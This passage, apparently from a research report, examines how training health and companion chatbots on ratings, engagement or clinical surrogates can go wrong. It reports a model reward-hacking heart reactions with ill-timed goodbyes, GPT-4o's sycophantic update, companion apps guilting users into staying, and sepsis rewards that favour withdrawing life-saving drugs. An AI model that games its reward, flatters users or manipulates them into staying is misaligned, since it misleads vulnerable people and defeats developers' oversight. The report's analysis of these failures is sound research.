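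Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The version with the highest weight on hearts also learned to say goodbye at the wrong time, sometimes turn after turn, to users who had typed only "ok" or gibberish. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people often give a heart as they leave a conversation they have enjoyed. The reward model couldn't distinguish this correlation from goodbyes causing hearts.

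Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A system that Meta had trained for engagement would presumably have asked more. Training for approval and training for engagement can therefore have opposite effects on a chatbot, and critics who treat them as one target will sometimes predict the wrong fault. For example, a chatbot trained on hearts might give the woman with the headache a quick, cheerful goodbye, while one trained on minutes of use might ask her a third round of questions.

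The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals, since people seldom reward a chatbot for saying no. Filtering out the examples that caused this made little difference, so the researchers relied on the separate safety score. In a health product, the other rewards would likewise have to supply almost all the medical judgement. Hearts did favour some good replies, though, such as a high-scoring one to an unhappy user that added a list of places to get help.

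Han and colleagues measured tone, helpfulness and safety but not whether the model agreed with users more, and they had no data on health outcomes. They found the goodbyes by reading conversations and counting a word. A habit of validating people's fears would be much harder to spot that way.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is the best-known case of sycophancy in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

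OpenAI says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. For someone having an anxious night, reinforcing negative emotions could matter much more than flattery.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and didn't fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second, OpenAI describes several changes, including the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

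A hypothetical example shows how that could happen. Suppose the main reward takes one point off a flattering reply, and each of three changes to training adds 0.4 points. With one or two of the changes, flattery still carries a net penalty. With all three, it gains 1.2 points, and training starts to favour it. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would have missed the problem.

OpenAI's account is good evidence of what it changed and why it released the model. Its standard tests looked good, but none of its pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk, but nobody flagged it in hands-on testing. The testers who had doubts were mostly worried about tone and style, and the company now says it was wrong to let the favourable A/B test outweigh those doubts.

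OpenAI's explanation of the cause is much less certain. It calls this an "early assessment" and writes that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account reports the obvious experiment of training the same model without the thumbs signal and comparing the two. The episode therefore shows that a sycophantic model can do well on user approval, but it is weaker evidence that training on approval made the model sycophantic.

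After the rollback, OpenAI said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, test for sycophancy before release and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down given within seconds, but it does not measure whether a user's health improved. The woman with the headache may be as pleased with her chatbot after a year as she was on the first night, whether or not its advice helped her.

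### Selection without a reward

A company can also make its chatbot more sycophantic by choosing which version to release, even if it doesn't reward flattery or engagement in training. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two replies people prefer, and "usage patterns". If people come back more often to a version that happens to flatter them, that version is more likely to be released.

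A simple model shows how this adds up. Suppose each update changes the chatbot's helpfulness and its flattery by independent, normally distributed amounts with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit, and retention depends on their sum. If the company releases only updates that raise retention, it will release about half of them, and each release will raise flattery by an average of 1/√π, or about 0.56 units. After 20 tests and ten releases, flattery has risen by about 5.6 units, although no one wanted it or trained for it. Helpfulness has risen by the same amount, so staff are right to think the product is improving.

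This selection is slower than reinforcement learning and easier to correct, because a company that measures sycophancy in the same test can reject a flattering version. But inspecting the training rewards would not reveal the selection.

Meta's researchers found a way to make such choices faster. They used their heart-predicting model to score ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, and the scores had a 0.95 correlation with the change in heart reactions in A/B tests. They suggest using the score to stop releases that would please users less, but only alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because alone it mainly measures positive tone. They chose hearts partly because hearts are linked with retention. A user whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for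 thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who like a product from the start may simply give more hearts.

### Replies to a goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or partners, often behave in ways that seem designed to increase engagement. In 2025, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes across six popular apps. In about two out of five, the chatbot responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting that they would miss something. In experiments with about 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

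People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The extra messages would look like a success if measured by session length, but might not if measured by ratings. Retention could also suffer, since the same tactics made people more inclined to leave the app for good. One of the six apps, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of the tactics, so companion chatbots don't have to behave this way.

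The results are consistent with an engagement target, since rewarding a system for longer sessions would tend to teach it such replies, but they don't prove that such a target produced the replies. A language model that plays a devoted partner may plead because partners plead in the fiction it was trained on, or because a designer wrote instructions for a clingy character. The companies may also have kept the behaviour after an A/B test without training for it. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the apps' instructions and rewards, or versions of the same chatbot from before and after training.

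### Whether people prefer sycophantic replies

This matters more if real users rate replies that please them higher. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was one of the better predictors of which reply people preferred in the human comparisons used to train chatbots. People also sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic reply to a correct one, though they usually chose the correct one.

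*The Company You Keep* (2026) cites more recent studies in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to resolve a conflict, less likely to correct a misconception and more inclined to think highly of themselves. In the research on conflict, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more willing to use the model again. This is similar to the conflict between ratings and treatment in an anxiety chatbot, but the studies measured attitudes shortly after a conversation rather than symptoms.

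In focus groups for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), people who recognised overt flattery still felt drawn to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes other users who noticed sycophancy, felt manipulated and stopped using AI for emotional matters, though some kept using it for practical tasks. Neither source establishes how common these reactions are. If users who dislike sycophancy stop bringing their emotional problems to a chatbot, they also stop rating those conversations, so the remaining feedback comes increasingly from people who like being agreed with.

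Sympathy makes the ratings harder to interpret. A frightened patient has good reason to reward a chatbot that takes her fear seriously. *Position* (2026), an essay that calls for language models optimised for well-being, argues that when raters reward affirmation, models fail to distinguish supporting a person from endorsing her beliefs. The data show the same thumbs-up whether the chatbot said "that sounds frightening" or "you're right to be worried about a tumour".

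Patients can also press for something they shouldn't have, such as an unnecessary antibiotic. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), which tests models in simulated emergency consultations, warns that training for satisfaction may teach models to break clinical guidelines when a patient's wishes conflict with the evidence.

### What newer tests measure

Developers can reduce sycophancy once they measure it. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, gives a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early measurements on live conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. OpenAI produced these figures itself and has since replaced GPT-5. In October 2025, the company said its standard tests of new models would also cover emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

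Tests by outside researchers suggest that a single score can miss how a model treats the users who matter most in health care. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models became more sycophantic when prompts included emotional context. The paper also describes systems that strategically adjust their replies to keep people engaged, but the result doesn't establish a strategy, since a model could have learned from ordinary human writing to go easy on someone who is upset. Whatever the cause, a developer who tests a health chatbot only with calm questions will probably underestimate its sycophancy.

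Many tests also stop after one reply. *CoMPASS* (2026) follows a conversation over several turns to see whether a model reinforces a user's one-sided attachment to it. It treats this as a separate fault from sycophancy because a model can have either fault without the other. A model can agree with a false sum without encouraging attachment. A chatbot could also answer the woman's question about headaches accurately every night, pass a test of sycophancy, and still teach her to turn to it whenever she is afraid.

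## Does feeling better after a conversation last?

A user can report her mood within a minute of closing a chatbot. Training on that report would teach the chatbot much the same things as training on her health if she still feels better a month later, but not if the relief is gone by the next evening. In the Leeds study of cancer check-ups, patients' anxiety fell straight after the appointment but was back at its old level by the next one. Several newer studies follow people who talk to chatbots for weeks or months, and one large trial measured both their mood after each conversation and their health at the end.

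### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot tries to form a relationship with its users. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses feelings, claims to have had experiences, confides in users and shows a personal interest in them. The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

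Developers usually change a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but users can talk it out of the role. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. The researchers took about 16,000 examples, each with a warm reply and a distant one, and trained a single list of numbers, v. Adding v to the activations at one layer made the warm replies more likely, and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. If h stands for the original activations, the steered model uses:

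h′ = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the model is steered. At 0 the model behaves as usual, and the trial used five values from −1 (most distant) to +1 (warmest). In simulated tests, a user's request for a different style shifted the steered model by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models given written instructions.

The vector changed sycophancy as well as warmth. Scores on sycophancy tests rose steadily with λ, from 37% at −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. The warm versions in the trial were therefore probably more sycophantic too, and the results can't separate the effects of the two traits.

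For the main trial, 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race, signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a value of λ. They also assigned half the participants to discuss their own lives (health, career, relationships) and half to debate government policy, and gave half of them a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten finished. In a separate trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered a final survey about a month later.

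### Less liking, more wanting

Researchers who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a gambler can keep wanting to play after he has stopped enjoying it. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly by asking people each Friday how strongly they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

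The table compares people who had a warm version (λ above 0) with people who had a distant one (λ below 0). Points are out of 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus distant |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | +11 points |
| How engaging, twentieth session | +4 points |
| Mood after a conversation, average over the month | +2.53 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (margin −0.05 to 0.05) |
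| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (margin −0.02 to 0.10) |
| Sadness at the end of the week's conversations | +6.04 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points |

The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank with each session, as their ratings fell by 0.17 points and the distant versions' ratings rose by 0.19. People found the two about equally helpful throughout.

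Kirk and colleagues measured mood only in people who discussed their own lives. Mood was higher after conversations with a warm version, but this small benefit fell by 0.12 points per session, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.04 for the distant versions. If both trends were linear, the warm versions' advantage shrank from about 3.3 points to 1.8 after a month.

The emotional health score combines questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general well-being, and the social health score covers loneliness and contact with family and friends. The margins of error rule out more than a very small average benefit from warmth on either score. Memory of earlier conversations made no difference to health either.

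Sadness at the end of the week rose in every group, by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the chatbot. Over the same month, they felt steadily less understood by it. Kirk and colleagues see this as wanting without liking, because attachment and mutual understanding usually deepen together in a healthy friendship.

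Kirk and colleagues also looked for wanting in people's behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could leave at once or spend time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, though they did not randomise people between the two trials. On average, people who used warm and distant versions of the chatbot did not differ significantly in how often they said goodbye, so the behavioural evidence is weaker than the evidence from the questionnaires.

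Kirk and colleagues then checked whether each participant's liking and wanting had risen or fallen over the month. In 23% of participants, liking fell while wanting rose, a pattern the researchers call a signal of dependency. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a warm version instead of a distant one, and for every 11 who discussed their own lives with a warm version instead of debating policy with a distant one.

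These figures don't mean that one user in 23 becomes addicted, because the pattern requires only that one line slopes down and the other up, however slightly. A final week in which everyone was losing the chatbot would tilt many of the wanting lines upward. The figure of 23 also rests on a one-sided test (p = 0.025), which looks for a difference only in the expected direction. A conventional two-sided test would put it right at the border of significance.

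### Training on first impressions

Developers usually collect preferences from single conversations, when warmth appeals to users most. A reward model trained on first-session ratings would assign warmth a value of 11 points, nearly three times the value users gave it by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overestimate how much people will approve of warmth in the long run.

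Training on ratings collected later would still favour warmth, but less strongly, since people still found the warm versions more engaging after a month. If both trends continued at the same pace, which nobody has tested, the warm versions would lose their lead in about the seventh week. Training on return visits instead might favour warmth more strongly, because return visits are closer to wanting than to liking, and the measures of wanting favoured the warm versions even as their appeal faded.

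Averaged over the month, engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship were highest at a λ of about 0.5, and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model was about as warm as their own at a λ of 0.28. A developer who adjusted warmth to raise ratings would therefore probably make such a model warmer and stop near the level that produced the most attachment.

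The trial is less informative about whether talking to a chatbot is good for people, because every participant talked to one. The warm chatbot did no more for health than the distant one, but both could have helped or harmed. Only the comparison with the single-session trial provides evidence on that question. After adjustment for initial health, people who had discussed their own lives for a month were no healthier than people who had only one session, while those who had debated policy were slightly healthier. But people in the two trials could have differed in other ways.

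In the main trial, where the researchers assigned topics at random, a month of personal conversations left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than a month of policy debates did. The difference is very small, but it is in the opposite direction to the one a company offering emotional support would hope for.

The participants were also ordinary members of the public, most of whom had little illness to relieve, and the model was a general-purpose one not designed for therapy. An average effect of zero could hide benefits for some people and harm to a few, such as those with health anxiety who find a warm chatbot more reassuring. Because each person had a fixed schedule of conversations, the trial couldn't show whether people who wanted more would have used the chatbot more.

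### Longer use of ChatGPT and Character.AI

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, with no upper limit. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text, a professional-sounding voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. According to OpenAI's report on the trial, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), 981 of the 2,539 people recruited completed it.

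The clearest randomised result is that people with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the professional voice and 4.4 for text. Effects on well-being are much less certain. In the March 2025 version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that both voices left people slightly less lonely than text did, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and that personal topics left them slightly lonelier than freely chosen topics did. These differences are about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The analysis also adjusts for time spent, which can distort a randomised comparison because the type of voice itself changed how long people spent.

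The trial is better known for its findings on heavy use. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But these are correlations, and a bad month may have led people to talk to ChatGPT more. The heaviest tenth of users had most often been assigned the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. So an engaging design raised use, and heavy use went with worse outcomes, but Fang and colleagues did not find that people with the engaging voice ended up worse off than people with text.

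Participants were on average slightly less lonely at the end of the study than at the start, but socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that these changes could be due to holidays or the season, since they had no group without a chatbot to compare against.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people for much longer. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. How intensively people used the chatbots at the start had no direct link with their well-being a year later. There was a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users, and those using the chatbots heavily at the second survey had lower well-being. Through this indirect link, someone whose use was one standard deviation higher at the start would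 be expected to score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company, because heavier users spent less time with other people in person. However, they measured in-person contact only at the second survey, along with later use and later well-being, so their data fit equally well with people turning to a chatbot after losing touch with friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original sample was also missing from that survey, mostly because people had left the recruitment website. People with higher well-being and heavier use were less likely to return, and the statistical correction for this relies on assumptions that the data can't confirm.

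### Trials that found a benefit

In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Flourish, the wellness app that used no emotional tactics when people said goodbye. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the user feels, briefly discusses the answer and suggests an activity, such as journaling, taking a walk or complimenting someone. The researchers randomly assigned 486 students at three American colleges to get the app or join a waiting list, and asked the app group to use it at least twice a week for six weeks.

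| Week | Positive mood, app | Positive mood, waiting list | Loneliness, app | Loneliness, waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.9 | 18.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 18.5 | 17.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 19.1 | 17.4 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 |

Positive mood is scored from 0 to 36 and loneliness from 3 to 9. The difference in mood grew from 0.23 standard deviations at week four to 0.33 at week six, when the study ended. About three-quarters of the difference came from a decline in the waiting-list group as the term went on, which Cachia and colleagues interpret as the app protecting students' mood. The app group also did better on resilience, mindfulness and a sense of belonging on campus.

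Students answered these surveys on a fixed schedule, not straight after using the app, so the scores are better evidence of lasting mood than a rating at the end of a conversation would be. But the app had no detectable effect on negative mood, depression, anxiety or stress. Students on the waiting list also knew they were getting nothing, and most of the p-values for the benefits were between 0.02 and 0.05, which is modest evidence when a trial measures so many outcomes. Two authors work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third, Julian De Freitas, advises it and owns shares.

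De Freitas also led the best-known experiments on chatbots and loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that 15 minutes with a companion chatbot lowered loneliness by 6.8 points out of 100, about as much as 15 minutes of chatting with a stranger. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. Earlier reviews had found no conclusive evidence that other technologies reliably reduce loneliness, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

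In another of their experiments, a companion chatbot lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, while a formal, task-focused assistant built on the same model lowered it by 2.1. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, which seemed to explain most of the difference. This fits Kirk and colleagues' finding that warmth improves mood in the moment.

A week-long experiment comes closer to testing whether the relief lasts. One group talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day and rated their loneliness before and after, while a control group only gave a daily rating. Loneliness fell on all seven days, from an average of 36.6 before the session to 30.7 after, and De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the chatbot consistently reduces loneliness over a week.

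People seem to have felt better for a while after each conversation, then come back about as lonely as people who had no chatbot. The chatbot group's average loneliness before sessions was 36.6, while the control group averaged 37.1 on day two, 35.0 on day three and 33.1 on day five. If relief had carried over from one day to the next, the chatbot group should have arrived less lonely than the control group. Loneliness also declined over the week at least as fast in the control group.

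### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from when the studies measured their outcomes. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes and found a clear benefit. In a single trial with the same chatbots throughout, Kirk and colleagues also found a benefit to mood within minutes, but no benefit to health after a month. The results are compatible if the relief is real but brief.

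Flourish is harder to explain this way because its effects lasted between sessions. The comparison group probably matters most. Cachia and colleagues compared an app with no app, while Kirk and colleagues compared one style of chatbot with another. If any friendly daily check-in lifts mood a little, that effect would show up in the first comparison but not the second. Cachia and colleagues accept that general engagement, such as feeling supported, could explain some of their results.

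The app's purpose is another plausible reason. Sunnie suggests things to do away from the app, often with other people, whereas Kirk and colleagues' warm versions offered a relationship with the chatbot itself. An exercise or a conversation with a classmate could still affect someone's mood days later. If so, developers could make use of this, because they can control what a chatbot recommends. But nobody has compared Flourish with an ordinary chatbot that people use just as often, so the evidence is indirect.

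Study length explains little, since the app group was already ahead at week four, when Kirk and colleagues took their final measurements. Differences between the participants may explain more. Students in the autumn term have many new people around them, so a nudge to talk to someone is easy to act on. A lonely 60-year-old might benefit less from the same advice.

The trials also disagree less than their headlines suggest. Cachia and colleagues found better mood but no change in depression or anxiety, and Kirk and colleagues found no change in a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being. Neither trial gives reason to expect a chatbot that cheers people up to also treat an illness.

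### When to ask about mood

Mood right after a conversation is a reasonable target when relief is the only aim, as it can be in terminal illness or a panic attack. Feeling better for an hour also has some value for a lonely person, provided it doesn't replace an evening with friends.

The usual way of scoring relief has a serious flaw when the illness is treatable. Suppose a chatbot's reward is the fall in the user's fear during each session, on a scale from 0 to 10. Reassurance takes the woman with the headache from 8 down to 3, but by the next night she is back at 8, so the chatbot earns 5 points a night, or 35 a week. If the relief lasted, each session would start where the last one ended, and the falls could add up to at most 8. A complete cure would therefore earn less than a quarter of what the chatbot gets in a week for relief that wears off every day.

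A developer can avoid this by rewarding lower fear between sessions instead of a drop in fear during them. The developer should ask the person about her fear at a fixed time, such as Wednesday at noon, whether or not she has used the product. Asking when she opens the app would mostly catch her when she is upset, and asking when she closes it would measure the relief she feels right after a session.

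Asking users how they feel the next day can show whether relief lasts overnight, but using their answers as the main training target would penalise exposure therapy and sleep restriction, which take longer to help. Cachia and colleagues report differences in mood beginning at week four. Four to six weeks is therefore a sensible minimum delay before measuring the outcome of a general well-being app, and for an anxiety treatment the delay should match the treatment's normal length. These figures are a judgement, because no trial has compared different delays to see which best predicts recovery.

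Waiting that long is feasible when comparing whole products. By the same calculation as before, detecting the week-six difference in the Flourish trial would take about 144 answers per group. But comparing two versions of one chatbot would usually take many more.

Ratings from just before and after a session can still serve as a warning. If, week after week, a user's distress falls sharply during each conversation but is just as high at the start of the next, the chatbot is probably soothing her without treating anything. A developer could find such users by asking two questions per session, then stop training on their ratings and have the chatbot suggest other help.

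## Clinical measures can mislead a system too

In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes their reasoning. A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra beats that come too early. These can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes unless someone restarts the heart. Doctors therefore expected fewer extra beats to mean fewer deaths. They could count the beats in a day with a portable recorder, but had to wait months or years to count deaths.

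### Fewer extra beats, more deaths

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, it enrolled people who had survived a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Patients first tried the drugs. For the main comparison, the researchers took only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed and randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded well by the measure doctors were using to judge the treatment.

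Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count for two of the three drugs after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

This is one extra death for every 21 people treated. The researchers stopped this part of the trial early. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that a follow-up trial of the third drug also ended early because more of the treated patients died.

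A developer who had added fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks as safety measures would still have concluded that the drug worked. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), found no difference between the groups on any of these measures and no explanation for the extra deaths.

The trial covered a few drugs in a high-risk group, and doctors have since applied its result to other kinds of heart disease without direct evidence. It would be a similar mistake to conclude from it that intermediate measures never work.

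### What a surrogate has to satisfy

Extra beats really did predict death after a heart attack, but prediction isn't enough. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition, which requires the treatment's whole effect on the endpoint to pass through the surrogate. In a simple linear version:

Effect on the endpoint = a × b + c

Here a is how much the treatment changes the surrogate, b is how much the endpoint changes for each unit of change in the surrogate, and c is the treatment's effect on the endpoint by other routes. The surrogate can stand in for the endpoint if b is known and c is zero. Suppose suppressing extra beats prevented one death per 100 patients. The drugs still raised deaths by 4.8 per 100, so their other effects must have caused 5.8 per 100. The beat count would have captured only the one death per 100 prevented.

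The value of c depends on the treatment, so a surrogate that worked for one drug can fail for the next. Each update to a system that keeps learning is in effect a new treatment, so evidence that a measure tracked recovery under last year's version gives little reason to expect that it will under next year's.

Answers to symptom questionnaires are a useful training target only if the system can't change them without changing the symptoms, because a patient can report milder symptoms without getting better.

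### Predicting cost instead of illness

A bad target can do harm even when the system doesn't treat patients itself. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Many use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, this kind of software scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used program's scores with the medical records and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital.

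The program automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

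The program was trained to predict patients' medical costs in the following year, and it did so well for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because poverty makes care harder to get, and that discrimination and distrust may also contribute. Leaving race out of the software's inputs did not prevent this problem.

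More data or a better model wouldn't have helped, since even a perfect forecast of cost would have ranked these patients too low. An audit that compared the forecasts with actual costs would have passed the program. To test the effect of the target, the researchers trained three new models in the same way but with different labels, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each ranked highest:

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
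|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The new label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training method.

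The new label may still miss some illness, because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record. Other targets share this weakness. If an asthma app measured success by a drop in emergency visits, a patient who stopped going because they could no longer afford it would count as a success.

### Rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with antibiotics, intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. The right doses of fluids and vasopressors are uncertain. Intensive care units record most of what happens to these patients, including whether they survive, so a developer can train a system directly on a clinical endpoint.

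The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which learned from old hospital records. According to *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), the system described each patient with 48 variables and chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. It received a reward when a patient survived and a penalty when one died. In the records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to the ones the system recommended.

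Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, a team that included some of the AI Clinician's developers, trained similar systems on records from 19,275 patients, with death within 90 days as the outcome (*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, 2018). The systems tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the average outcome of aggressive treatment was poor. Almost none had gone untreated, so nothing in the records contradicted the estimate that doing very little would work better. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes the same criticism, that this kind of learning can assign high but unreliable values to rare treatments.

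The system's advice was dangerous even though its target was survival, which is about as good an endpoint as medicine has. The right target doesn't help when the records a system learns from contain no information about the option it recommends.

Another drawback of survival at 90 days is that much of what happens after intensive care is outside the system's control. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, argue that penalising a system for a death 60 days after discharge could teach it that stabilising the patient was a mistake. The survival reward they use for comparison therefore counts only deaths in intensive care. That is fairer, but it would not penalise a treatment that kept patients alive just long enough to be moved to another ward.

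A reward given only at the end also requires a lot of data, as *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (2022) points out, and many researchers add rewards for intermediate signs, which are easier to exploit. Xu and colleagues warn that a reward for keeping blood pressure between 70 and 80 will favour any drug that pushes it into that range, whether or not the patient benefits.

The SOFA score grades the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, but its circulation grade depends partly on treatment. In the original version, a patient on a high dose of vasopressor gets 4 points, while one with low blood pressure and no vasopressor gets 1. A system rewarded for lowering the score could take 3 points off by stopping the drug that is keeping the patient alive. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its reward from a smoothed version of SOFA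 and subtracts a penalty for heavy vasopressor use. The penalty discourages overtreatment, but it also increases the reward for withdrawing the drug.

In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) used records of 25,370 intensive-care stays to test different rewards with the same algorithm. They compared their own reward with three others: survival alone, survival plus SOFA and lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation), and survival plus an early-warning score for vital signs. Their own reward came from discharge summaries. A language model graded the patient's course in each summary from 1 (rapid death) to 5 (good recovery), and its grades agreed with clinicians' about as well as clinicians' grades agreed with each other. A second model learned from those grades to score individual treatment decisions.

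The policies trained on the usual rewards favoured heavier treatment. The one trained on summaries preferred minimal treatment for the less ill, and moderate fluids with selective use of vasopressors for the sickest. It was linked to survival about as strongly as the survival-trained policy was, and more strongly to faster recovery. Rewarding survival here led to heavier treatment, the opposite of what Gottesman and colleagues saw. A likely reason is the difference in algorithm. Tan and colleagues used one that penalises choices doctors rarely made, which removes the untested option of not treating the sickest patients.

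The evidence that the summary-based policy is better is weak, though. Tan and colleagues checked whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were close to the policy's. A policy that recommends low doses will mostly match the care of patients who needed little treatment. The analysis adjusted for how ill patients were at the start, but a patient who deteriorated on the second day would have received more drugs and also had a worse outcome. One of the recovery measures counts days without vasopressors, ventilation or dialysis, so heavier treatment lowers it by definition. Tan and colleagues describe their results as associations, not proof that the policy is best.

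### Scoring a policy on old records

Researchers cannot ethically try an unproven dosing policy on patients just to measure the death rate, so they estimate the policy's value from past cases. The usual method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the policy would have. For each decision, it takes the treatment the patient received and divides the policy's probability of choosing it by the doctors' probability of choosing it. It then multiplies these ratios over the whole stay to get that patient's weight.

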